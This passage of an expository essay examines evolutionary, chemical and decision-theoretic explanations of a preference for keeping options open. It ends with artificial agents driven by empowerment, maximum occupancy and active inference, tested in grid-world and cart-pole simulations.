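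Spurrett's argument explains preferences between actions, such as eating and drinking. He extends it to menus through what he calls chunking. An animal may save effort by first deciding whether to forage or rest, and only then deciding how to forage. The first decision is in effect between menus, and Spurrett points out that the animal can make it without comparing everything on them. It might use a rough sign of a menu's value, such as how many feeding places are nearby. An animal that relied on this sign would sometimes give up something of value for useless options. Spurrett does not propose this particular shortcut, but selection could produce something close to a liking for options in themselves in this way.

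In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson explains why animals value things besides offspring. He considers an individual that must repeatedly choose between gambles with unknown odds. If it has a suitable scale for valuing the outcomes, it can learn to choose well by a simple rule, without forming beliefs about probabilities. Some animals come close to this. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources that yielded food at different, unknown rates. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible total.

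The birds could learn because they got many results, but an animal that judged its diet by its number of offspring would get very few. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and for option B these probabilities are reversed. An individual that tries each once, keeps the one that did better and breaks ties at random will settle on B a third of the time. An individual born with a taste for A will always choose the better option. Its taste reflects the results of many ancestors' choices rather than just two results of its own.

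This argument suits options that are rarely needed. Suppose an animal lives for ten years and needs a second water hole only in a severe drought, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. The animal has a 60 per cent chance of never experiencing such a drought. Most animals that learned only from their own experience would conclude that the second water hole was a waste of time, and some of them would die of thirst. An inherited preference for keeping another water hole within reach could save them.

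Robson also compares an animal's tastes to how the chess program Deep Blue scored positions. The program could not calculate to the end of a game, so it looked a few moves ahead and gave points for pieces and features of the position that tended to lead to a win. A program could give points for having many moves available, in line with McCarthy's remark that players avoid cramped positions, but it would then sometimes give up something useful for moves it would never make.

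Tastes of this kind seem to matter even for people who can calculate. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. People with damage to part of the frontal lobes kept drawing from the losing decks even after they understood why they should stop. Unlike healthy participants, they showed no sign of reacting emotionally to those decks. Understanding the consequences of a choice may therefore not be enough to make someone choose well.

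### Which likings selection would favour

A built-in liking has to improve on what the animal would do without it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when it does. In their model an animal can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a risky meal. If it accepts, it has probability p of surviving to reproduce, and if it rejects, it has probability q. It cannot observe these probabilities directly, so it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. An animal that cares only about reproducing accepts when δ is positive. If it also gets a reward y from the act of accepting, it accepts when y + δ is positive. The reward that gives it the best chance of reproducing satisfies

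E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The animal should be indifferent when accepting and rejecting are in fact equally good on average. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best reward is zero.

The same formula can apply to the decision to keep a second feeding ground. Suppose that when an animal's estimate of the benefit is t, the true benefit averages 0.05 + 0.5t. Keeping the feeding ground is then worthwhile whenever t is above −0.1, so selection favours a reward of 0.1 for keeping it. This holds even if the animal usually overestimates the benefit, for example by estimating 0.4 when the true average is 0.25. Only its errors when the estimate is near zero matter, because a small reward doesn't change its other decisions.

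If the true benefit averaged −0.05 + 0.5t instead, selection would favour a penalty of 0.1 for keeping the feeding ground, and the animal would seem to dislike having options. The theory therefore predicts a liking for options if animals with no feeling about them would underrate them in close cases, and an aversion if those animals would overrate them.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply their theory mainly to how a menu makes an agent feel, and they mostly find reasons to dislike extra options. Suppose that a hunter thinks food is plentiful and is inclined to pass up a steak. If he would have to hunt for it, he may well be right, because he can see how dangerous this hunt will be. If the steak is in front of him, he is more likely to be wrong, because a famine may still come next year. A fixed pleasure from eating steak cannot be right for both cases. In one of their numerical examples, the best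 solution is a bonus of 1/8 for accepting an option and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing it when it is in plain view. A hunter who is going to refuse a steak in front of him would therefore be happier if it were not there, just as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would be happier without the burger.

If the option in the example is usually harmful, the penalty becomes a reward, and the agent gains 1/4 by refusing the option when it is in plain view. The agent would give something up to get a menu that included an option it knew it would refuse, so its preference would not come only from the result. But its pleasure would come from refusing one particular kind of thing, which is no reason to want a third car or a third image. Samuelson and Swinkels also expect penalties for refusing attractive options to be more common than rewards for refusing harmful ones.

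Their explanation of common fears better supports a related trait. In their example, a person who crosses a swamp full of poisonous snakes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite each time and otherwise notices nothing. He cannot learn from experience to be careful, because the first bite kills him. A poisonous mushroom may kill 2 in 1,000 people who eat it, but it makes the others ill, so most of them learn to avoid it. Selection should therefore produce a stronger fear of snakes than of mushrooms.

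Having only one way out is dangerous in the same way as the swamp. An animal can use a burrow with a single exit for months, then die the first time something blocks the exit. An inherited fear of being trapped would help such an animal survive. It would also fit Shin and Ariely's suggestion that people in the door game disliked losing doors, not that they wanted more of them.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) prove that, under certain conditions, an individual will make the best choices if it values its offspring and, separately, some of its own actions. This built-in liking for certain actions should be stronger where the history of its species is a more precise guide than what the individual can learn for itself. Such an individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, so its liking for food would be intrinsic. Rayo and Robson contrast food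 with money, which people want for what it can buy.

Options may be more like money than food. Food has helped animals survive almost everywhere, but whether a second water hole is useful depends on where the others are and how full they are this year. An individual has better information about this than an inherited taste could reflect. Rayo and Robson's theory therefore suggests that most preferences for options would be derived. The exceptions would be preferences for options that guard against disasters too rare or too deadly for an individual to learn from.

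### When the value of flexibility depends on others

A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once almost every member of a population has it, a rare alternative cannot spread. In the weather model, the type with the higher geometric mean is stable. Price and Jones use the same test for genes. A common gene is stable if its carriers multiply faster in the long run than carriers of a rare variant.

However, the weather does not get worse when more animals adapt to it. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise assume that an animal's success doesn't depend on how common its type is. Food is different, because animals compete for it.

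Suppose a population lives on berries and nuts. The value of each food to an animal is 10 minus 8 times the share of the population eating it. Specialists eat only berries. Flexible animals eat whichever food is worth more, but the ability to eat both reduces the value they get by 1. If everyone is a specialist, each animal gets 2, and a lone flexible animal can eat nuts and get 10 − 1 = 9. If everyone is flexible, they divide equally between the two foods and get 6 − 1 = 5 each, while a lone specialist gets 6. So a population of only one type is not stable. The population settles at about 44 per cent flexible animals, where both types get 5.5.

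Flexible animals even out the crowding, which reduces the benefit of being able to switch. So selection may spread flexibility through only part of a population, even in conditions that reward it. If one flexible animal would do well among specialists, it does not follow that all of them should become flexible.

Robson cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that flexible behaviour is more advantageous when other species are flexible too, which could lead to an arms race. For example, a hare that always runs to the same hole is safe from a fox that never learns, but a fox that learns can wait for it there. Having fewer options can also be an advantage, however, because an animal that cannot retreat may deter a rival, like the army that burned its bridge.

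### Untested stories, by-products and specialists

One can easily imagine how almost any trait might have helped an ancestor. Robson acknowledges the danger of "just-so" stories, invented to fit a single trait, and recommends general, complete models as a protection. A good model can show that an explanation is consistent, but showing that selection worked that way requires evidence. Spurrett cites the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument that natural selection does not always tend to maximise fitness, so the claim that a trait is an adaptation needs empirical support. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores useful ideas from other work on evolution, and thinks these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

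Robson, Samuelson and Swinkels explain why natural selection would give animals a taste for things like food and sex. Their explanation extends to options only if animals can detect when they have more options, inherited changes could attach a reward to having more, and animals without that reward would keep too few options. Each of these may be true, but none follows from the fact that animals like food.

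A liking for choice could also be a by-product of learning from rewards. An animal that learns this way comes to value a situation more when it turns out better than expected, and less when it turns out worse. An animal that can choose between two feeding grounds will usually eat better than one that is assigned to one of them, so it may come to value having a choice, much as people come to value money. Selection would have favoured the ability to learn, and the liking for choice would have come with it. Spurrett notes that researchers have found reward learning in bees, crabs and relatives of the octopus as well as in mammals and birds, so this explanation relies only on a widespread ability.

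The behaviour of Perdue's monkeys fits a learned liking fairly well, since they came to prefer choosing only after enough experience in which the alternative was a random order. A learned liking could take a long time to fade after choosing stops bringing better results. If an animal corrects a tenth of its error on every trial, 20 trials will remove 88 per cent of the extra value it puts on choosing. If it corrects only a thousandth, 100 trials will remove less than 10 per cent. Munuera's participants still preferred the free path at the end of the experiment, but they had been making choices all their lives, so their lasting preference doesn't show that the liking is inborn.

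The success of specialists is a problem for any claim that selection generally favours keeping options open. In the weather model, specialists win easily when 95 per cent of generations are A. Mace finds a similar limit in her model of herding. A household with livestock worth less than about 84 female goats should keep only goats, and should buy camels once it is richer. If a poor household keeps as many camels as it can, it avoids sudden losses, but its herd grows too slowly to feed the family and it has to sell breeding females every year. Keeping as many camels as possible is the best policy for surviving the next two or three years, but it is a worse policy over fifty years.

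Flexibility also has disadvantages that the goats and camels don't illustrate. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that the human brain uses a great deal of energy, that babies' large heads make birth dangerous for their mothers, and that children take many years to develop. An adaptive explanation can allow for these disadvantages by specifying the conditions under which the benefits of flexibility outweigh them, but its proponents then have to show that the ancestors of the animals in question lived under those conditions.

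### Testing for an adaptation

The two explanations make different predictions about animals that have never gained anything by choosing. Experimenters could raise chicks so that paths with and without a choice always led to the same food. The chicks should still prefer the path with a choice if the preference is inborn, but should have no preference if animals learn it from getting better results. The experimenters would have to equalise the sights and information on the two paths, as Catania and Sagvolden did with their pigeons. To measure how strong the preference was, they would also have to give the chicks less food on the path with a choice.

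Comparing closely related species would provide another test. If selection is responsible, a species whose ancestors had to change their diet with the seasons should like having options more than one whose ancestors ate the same food all year, even if experimenters raise both on identical rewards. If the preference is a by-product, the two species should differ only if they learn differently, which experimenters could measure separately. Finding that a liking for choice runs in families would not be enough to show that selection is responsible, because animals may also inherit how they learn.

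Researchers have already made contrasting predictions of this kind about risk. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* compares people who maximise their chance of reaching the number of points they need to survive with people who maximise their average reward. Those maximising their chance of survival should accept more gambles when the environment is poor, but its richness should not affect those maximising average reward.

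Experimenters could test Rayo and Robson's theory on options by comparing a second fire exit with a second dessert. Most people have never needed a second fire exit, but many of their ancestors must have needed another way out. A second dessert is something most people have often been glad of, and they can judge whether they want one. The liking should therefore be stronger for the exit if it is inherited, and stronger for the dessert if people learn it from their own rewards. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters would have to convince people that neither could be of any use to them this time, and then see which they would still pay for.

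## Whether stability explains the preference

Some scientists have traced purposes back to stability, which is more general than natural selection because a thing can last without reproducing. For example, an animal with a second way out of its burrow is less likely to die there, whether or not it breeds. But a system is stable if it continues to exist, whereas a preference is stable if an agent that could change it would keep it. Neither kind of stability implies the other, since a woman may live to ninety and change her mind about everything, and a gambler may remain devoted to a habit that ruins him. Persistence might explain why many surviving systems keep several options open, but it takes a separate argument to show that an agent would continue to want to.

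### Survival without reproduction

An absorbing state is one that a system can't leave once it has entered it, such as death. Suppose that each exit from a burrow has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in any month, and that an animal with no open exit dies. Survivors repair the damage before the next month. An animal with one exit has a 0.9 chance of surviving the month. If it has two exits that collapse independently, it dies only when both do, so its chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Over 50 months the difference becomes very large:

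0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, but 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

About 60 per cent of the animals with two exits are still alive, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the others. If only 100 of 10,000 animals had two exits at the start, about 61 of them would remain, along with about 51 of the other 9,900. Most of the survivors would have two exits, although none had bred or learned anything.

The result depends on what closes the exits. Floods might close every exit in 5 per cent of months, while each exit also has a separate 5 per cent chance of collapsing each month. In that case, only 7 per cent of the animals with two exits survive for 50 months. A second exit may also let in predators. In the original example, it shortens the animal's life if each exit admits a deadly predator in more than about 9 per cent of months. Keeping several ways forward is therefore only one way to avoid absorbing states, and it sometimes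 works badly.

In *Viability Theory* (1991), the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin gave a general account of how to stay out of such states. He starts with the limits a system must stay within, such as the range of body temperatures an animal can survive. The viable region is the set of states from which at least one course of action will keep the system within those limits.

Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge it is still on the road but already outside the viable region, because it will go over whatever the driver does with the pedals, even though she can press them in as many ways as she could a kilometre back. A parked car with an empty tank has hardly any options but is safe. Viability requires only one way forward that works. Having several is useful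 when the driver can't be sure which one will work, for example because the brakes may fail, and her preference for having several is then derived from her preference for staying safe.

### Stability through replacement

Survivorship only removes things. After 1,000 months, about one in 23,000 of the animals with two exits would still be alive, so a population can last only if something replaces its losses. The chemist Addy Pross based a theory of life on this kind of replacement. In Sean Carroll's interview *Addy Pross on Dynamics, Stability, and Life*, Pross explains that chemists usually call a thing stable if it is low in energy, like a ball at the bottom of a valley, while in everyday speech a thing is stable if it persists. The great fountain in Geneva is stable only in the everyday sense, since its water is always falling and a pump keeps replacing it.

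In *The origin of life*, Pross and Pascal (2013) call the corresponding property of living things dynamic kinetic stability. The paper applies the term only to populations of things that copy themselves, such as certain molecules or bacteria. Individual members keep breaking down, but the population persists because new copies replace them. This requires a continual supply of energy-rich building blocks, and copying must be much faster than the reverse reaction. According to *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, the stability of such a molecule depends on the balance between how fast it forms and how fast it is destroyed.

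This is different from being durable, as an example with invented numbers shows. A molecule of type A lasts 5 hours on average and makes 0.8 copies of itself an hour when building blocks are plentiful. A molecule of type B lasts 100 hours but makes only 0.02 copies an hour. Both copying rates fall in proportion to the supply of building blocks. Type A stops increasing when the supply is down to a quarter of its original level, because each molecule then makes 0.2 copies an hour, just enough to replace losses. At that level, type B makes 0.005 copies an hour and loses 0.01, so it dies out even though its molecules last longer.

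Pross and Pascal use this competition to extend natural selection to chemistry. They hold that replicating systems tend to give way to ones that are more stable in this sense, and that what biologists call "fitness" is this same stability in living systems. The origin of life and its later evolution would then be a single process. As support, they cite experiments with RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Lincoln and Joyce found that two RNAs that helped build each other replicated quickly and could continue indefinitely, while the best single RNA replicated slowly and could not be sustained. Vaidya and colleagues found that three RNAs in a cooperative cycle could outcompete the same three working separately. In these cases, greater stability came from molecules depending on one another, which is different from any of them having more alternatives.

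The theory gives little guidance about which traits will last. Pross and Pascal call the tendency of systems to become more stable "almost axiomatic", since it follows from what "stable" means. Pascal, Pross and Sutherland (2013), in *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life*, add that the concept implies that one competitor will tend to drive out the others, but not which one, since that depends on circumstances. The theory therefore can't show that systems that keep their options open will win.

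Pross describes one case in which replacement makes a system more flexible. A cell has an internal skeleton of tiny tubes, which it constantly builds up and breaks down. It can stiffen the skeleton by putting more of the material into tubes, or soften it by putting in less, which makes it easier for the cell to move or transport things. The cell uses energy all the time to maintain a structure it can quickly alter. This resembles giving something up to keep an option open, but the chemistry works the same way whether or not anything in the cell represents one state of the skeleton as better than another.

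### From persistence to purpose

Pross and others go further and claim that stability explains purpose. *How can a chemical system act purposefully?* traces purposeful behaviour to the kinetics of replication. Pascal and Pross (2022), in *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition*, start from the fact that a bacterium swims towards food and away from toxins, as if it had an aim. They now also apply dynamic kinetic stability to fountains and to a gel that lasts only while chemical fuel keeps renewing it. All such systems depend on their surroundings to exist, and Pascal and Pross regard this dependence as the beginning of a mental state. But they deny that a fountain has any cognition, because cognition also requires replication, which lets a system "remember" useful changes by passing them on and "learn" as better versions replace worse ones.

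But a population can learn in this sense without any of its members learning. The type B molecules disappeared because they copied too slowly, and no type A molecule ever compared the two types.

Another line of work starts from networks of reactions instead of replicating molecules. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) describe how such networks could organise themselves into systems with goals. They use a mathematical theory of "organisations", which are networks that produce nothing outside their own set of ingredients and replace everything they use up. According to *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of this research by the Brussels centre CLEA, an organisation has a goal only if it can also recover from disturbances. A liquid heated from below may start to circulate in regular cells, but CLEA doesn't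 count these as goal-directed because a slightly smaller temperature difference can destroy them.

This work connects goals with resilience, which is easy to mistake for having options. CLEA's simulations suggest that organisations are more resilient if they have a large "basin of attraction", meaning that they return to the same pattern from many disturbed states, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl wherever one pushes it. An agent with open options can instead reach many different states from its current one. CLEA also finds groups of organisations that turn into one another when disturbed and are more resilient together than separately. Such a network has several possible futures, but the disturbance determines which one occurs. The researchers don't yet know under what conditions large basins arise, so the scenario is still partly a hypothesis.

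Even the step from self-maintenance to goals is doubtful. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that the usual definitions of a self-maintaining system also cover some non-living reactions whose products speed up their own production. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, draw a more modest conclusion from self-maintenance. They imagine moving a thing to a random place in its normal surroundings and ask whether it could still survive and reproduce. A beehive usually could, but a heart could not, because a surgeon would have to connect it in exactly the right place. Passing the test makes the beehive only a candidate for having goals, and they leave open whether it has any.

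### Lasting without a preference

Some things last without keeping many options open. A diamond lasts because it is hard to destroy. A bacterial spore survives drought by shutting down nearly all its activity, so it can do very little until water returns. Koalas have lasted as a species while living almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves. Pross and Pascal's example of persistence is the cyanobacteria, which have kept a recognisable form for billions of years. The things that last include flexible things, inflexible things and things that do nothing at all.

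A flexible organism need not have a preference either. A bird might change its diet by reflex, for example. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, lists three ways an organism might cope with a change such as rising temperature: protecting its interior from the change, acting on its surroundings to reverse it, or moving somewhere else. Only moving requires access to a second place to live, and an organism may get there by swimming toward cooler water, without comparing the two places.

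Biologists and philosophers dispute whether this kind of behaviour shows that organisms are agents. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the idea that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain. They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but think natural selection explains this except in the few lineages whose complex nervous systems can represent goals.

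Their main objection is that the same behaviour fits many possible goals. If a goal is simply a state that a system reliably reaches, then death and staying close to the ground are goals of every animal. One also cannot assume that an organism's goal is to go on living. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. DiFrisco and Gawne would also describe a bacterium's "choice" to switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose differently. They regard *E. coli*, which can make this switch, as a system with two stable states, like some non-living chemical reactions.

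The science writer Philip Ball replies to DiFrisco and Gawne in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He defends agency as a real property that arises from molecular mechanisms and natural selection, just as melting is real although it arises from the movement of molecules. He thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon that needs explaining for a rival explanation. Selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but it doesn't explain whether a particular hare will turn left or right, which depends on the terrain, how tired it is and what it has learned. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, also rejects their description of agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), she says that she uses "agency" to mean the physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and that one can test whether organisms have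 it.

Ball is right that a goal can be real even though selection produced it. A fox that evolved to hunt hares is still trying to catch the hare in front of it. But his reply doesn't make it easier to tell which goal an organism has, which is the main difficulty with a preference for open options. An animal that digs a second exit might want an exit, want to survive or want to have options, or it might want nothing and dig by reflex. Observers would need the cost test to rule out a merely derived preference. According to Quanta Magazine, there is not yet a proper theory of agency, and such a theory would have to explain how organisms determine their goals and whether anything inside them represents those goals.

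### Whether an agent would keep the preference

None of these chemists and biologists considers whether an agent that could rewrite its own preferences would keep a preference for open options. Answering that question requires reasoning from the definitions of derived and intrinsic preferences, with invented numbers. Suppose a traveller could take a pill that would permanently remove her wish to keep options open.

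If her preference is derived, the pill is pointless or harmful. On a day when she knows she will drive, she has no wish to pay for access to the train, so the pill has nothing to remove. The next week she may be unsure again, and access may be worth 4 to her, as in the earlier example. If she still cares about arriving and can still calculate, she will pay for it even if she has taken the pill. The pill could stop her only by damaging her ability to get what she wants. A derived preference returns whenever she could learn something useful before choosing, so she doesn't have to protect it.

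She might also have turned the preference into a habit to save effort. Suppose that a second option costs 1 and is worth 4 in 30 of 100 decisions and nothing in the rest. If she always buys it, she gains 120 − 100 = 20. If she checks each time and buys only when it is useful, she gains 30 × 3 = 90, less the effort of checking. The habit is better if the effort of each check is equivalent to more than 0.7. An agent revising itself might sensibly keep such a habit, although it would lead to some useless purchases. Those purchases would not pass the cost test, because she wouldn't know at the time that the option was useless.

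An agent with an intrinsic preference has a different reason to refuse the pill. Suppose the traveller values having each of 50 options at 1, knows she will never use any of them, and must give up 20 in total to keep them. She refuses the pill because, by her present standards, keeping the preference is worth 50 − 20 = 30, while taking the pill is worth nothing, since she would then let the options go. This fits a more general result by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that rational agents tend to favour preserving their desires. If she had already taken the pill, she would regard the 20 as wasted and not want the preference back. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that the preference is good for her, since someone who likes full bookshelves would have the same reason to keep that liking.

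She would take the pill if that left her with more options. Suppose the 20 goes to a blackmailer who threatens to take the options away, and he threatens only people who mind losing them. Once she has taken the pill, he has no reason to threaten her, so she keeps all 50 options and the 20. By her present standards this is worth 70 instead of 30, because she values having the options even if she will no longer care about them. Her reason is like that of Parfit's man, who took a drug to make a robber's threats useless.

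An intrinsic preference for open options also differs from most other preferences because it can apply to itself. A traveller who likes having options may want to remain free to change her preferences, including this one. She can want this without wanting to change them, just as she can like having a train available even if she always drives. But she can make the preference permanent only by giving up an option, and if she doesn't, she may eventually lose it.

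Whether she should make her preference permanent depends on how likely she is to lose it. Suppose she has ten ordinary options each year for 50 years and values each at 1 a year. If she makes the preference permanent, she keeps them all, for a total value of 500. If she doesn't, she has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing the preference and letting the options go. She can then expect to keep them for about 32 years, worth 318, plus the value of being free to change. That freedom must be worth more than about 3.6 a year to justify the risk. If it counts as just one more option, worth 1 a year, she should make the preference permanent. If the yearly chance of losing the preference were 0.2 per cent, the freedom would need to be worth only about 0.5 a year, so at 1 a year she should leave herself free to change.

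## Artificial agents built to keep options open

A programmer could directly give a machine an intrinsic preference for open options, though it is uncertain whether natural selection or persistence has given any animal one. McCarthy wanted robots to be able to represent the thought that a larger set of choices is better. To make a robot act on that thought, its programmer has to supply a way to score situations by the choices they offer, and researchers have proposed several.

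### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed scoring a situation by how much an agent in it could affect what it will observe later. They treat the agent as if it sent messages to itself, writing them with its actions and reading them with its sensors. Its empowerment is the most information it could send in this way, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

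empowerment = the highest value of H(S) − H(S | A) over all ways of choosing actions.

Here A is the action, S is the later observation, and H is entropy in bits, the measure of spread that Schwartenbeck and his co-authors used. H(S) is the spread of possible observations, and H(S | A) is the spread that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it can reliably bring about any of many different observations.

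If every action has one certain result, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and can see which square it is on:

| Position | Squares it can be on after one action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
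| Against one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| In a trap, or dead | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the moves run into walls, so they have the same result as staying put. A robot that maximises empowerment will move away from walls and keep out of traps, although its program contains no instructions about either.

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. Suppose the robot has only two buttons, one for left and one for right, and faulty wiring reverses the command 10 per cent of the time. If it presses each button equally often, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0.47 bits, so its empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the wiring reverses half of all commands, its empowerment is zero, even though it can still end up in either place. Empowerment is therefore a better measure of choice than entropy alone. It is zero for someone who must accept the result of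 a coin toss, and 1 bit for greedy John when both of his actions are available.

When results are certain, empowerment ranks menus by counting, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, except that it counts distinct observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as measuring the options that are both available and visible to an organism. A red car and a blue car would count as one option for a colour-blind robot and as two for a robot with good colour vision. Empowerment therefore handles the objection about nearly identical options without assuming anything about what the robot wants from a car, but the count depends on what the robot can see.

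*Empowerment*, a survey of this research by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), explains why an agent might have such a measure built in. Most people think it's better to own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they don't reach this view by imagining their whole lives with and without one. Salge and his co-authors suggest that evolution may have given animals a general liking for being prepared, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. The idea resembles Robson's explanation of inherited tastes.

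### A bridge over lava

Salge, Glackin and Polani later let agents rebuild a small world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014). Each agent had 12 possible actions, including walking, picking up a block and putting it down. It had an exact model of how the world worked. To score a situation, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different places where it ended up. Each turn, it took the action that led to the highest-scoring situation.

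In one world, a stream of lava separated the small area where the agent started from a larger one. The agent would die if it stood next to a lava block. It usually picked up a block of earth from one square away from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Salge and his co-authors hadn't given it a goal of crossing or a penalty for dying. A dead agent can't go anywhere, so death has a score of zero. Picking up the block and then placing it each raised the score by bringing more places within reach. The agent chose only its next action, without looking for a good position 15 steps away, and the bridge resulted from a series of small improvements.

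Changing an agent's body changed what it built. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent removed blocks because they only got in its way. An agent that could neither fly nor climb mostly left the world as it was. Digging would have let it reach lower levels, but it could never have climbed out. Its score still included those lower levels as places it could reach, so much of the score came from holes it would never dig.

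### Maximising the variety of future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, on which an agent should act so as to visit as many future paths of actions and states as possible. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × [α × H(A | sₜ) + β × H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)], summed over all future steps t.

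The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in the state it has reached, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is. The weights α and β determine how much each entropy matters, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The principle uses natural logarithms, so its values are in nats, not bits.

A dead agent has one "action", which is to stay dead, so both entropies stay at zero. An agent that can expect variety while it lives will therefore avoid death even without a reward for surviving. If β is 0, α is 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that always has five safe actions can expect a total of ln 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) ≈ 161, compared with 0 if it dies.

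However, under this principle life has value only for its variety. An agent that is alive but can do only one thing for ever also has a total of 0. If we give that agent a second action that kills it, the formula makes it take the fatal action about 3 per cent of the time, because dying is the only variety it can get. It therefore lasts about 30 steps on average. With two safe actions as well as the fatal one, it would practically never kill itself, even if both safe actions were buttons that did nothing. Such buttons would add nothing to its empowerment, because they lead to the same observation. With β at 0, the maximum occupancy principle counts them as two options, so it has the same difficulty with red and blue cars as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms.

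Programmers often measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from a default, such as choosing among the available actions at random. Changing the formula slightly to use this measure would remove the preference for having more actions. With random choice as the default, each step scores H(A | s) minus the logarithm of the number of actions available. The best possible score with five actions is ln 5 − ln 5 = 0, the same as for a dead agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors show that an agent with only this objective wanders at random and doesn't avoid death.

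### Grids, cats and poles

Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors tested the principle in a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. The agents lost a unit of energy at every step and died when they had none left. An agent that maximised occupancy eventually visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went straight to food, with almost no variation in its route. The researchers compared it with an agent that got a reward for eating and acted at random just often enough for the two to live equally long. The reward-seeking agent stayed near one food source most of the time. A third agent, which always moved at random, died before it had seen much of the grid.

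In another grid, a simulated cat chased a simulated mouse, and the mouse often led the cat around an obstacle to reach the food. A mouse that maximised occupancy went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time, because it had found one route that worked and had no reason to use another.

The third test was a pole hinged to a moving cart. The agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. An agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole almost upright, as far as possible from failure. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side, sometimes close to the limit. The empowerment agent also favoured the upright position, because a small push there can send the pole either way. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a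 room and a food source.

These tests show that an agent can maximise empowerment by standing in a well-connected place, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do. Occupancy depends on what the agent will actually do, so an option it never uses contributes nothing. Ahn and Sarver's first condition, that an agent sometimes uses any option that improves its menu, holds for occupancy but not for empowerment.

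### Active inference and uncertain food

In active inference, the theory that Schwartenbeck and his co-authors tested on people, an agent has a model of the world and a set of states it prefers, such as being well fed. It chooses actions that it expects will keep risk and ambiguity low. Risk is how far its future states will depart from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how little its observations will reveal about the true state of the world. The agent may therefore explore, but mainly to learn about the world or to stay within its preferred states.

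Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that all three approaches maximise entropy under constraints. An empowered agent seeks varied observations, provided it can control them. An active inference agent keeps its future states varied, provided they fit its model and preferences. Kiefer thinks the maximum occupancy principle also has a constraint, though a hidden one. When a real animal dies, its body breaks down and its matter spreads out, which increases entropy, so an agent that wanted only entropy should find death attractive. Occupancy agents avoid death because their designers separate the agent's actions from the rest of the world and define death as a single repeated state.

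Kiefer is right that this makes survival partly an assumption of the model. An agent that values only its own actions doesn't value the disorder of its corpse, but someone has to decide what counts as its own action. Kiefer also criticized the comparisons between the theories because the agents tested could see everything, so active inference had no ambiguity to reduce.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, have since compared the theories in a world that agents can't fully see. Two food sources stand in opposite corners of a grid of 25 squares. Each may be full or empty, and an agent finds out which only by going there. In between, it keeps an estimate of the probability that each source has food. The occupancy agent reached both sources in 94 per cent of its lives. The table compares it with the active inference agent whose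 lifespan was closest to its own:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

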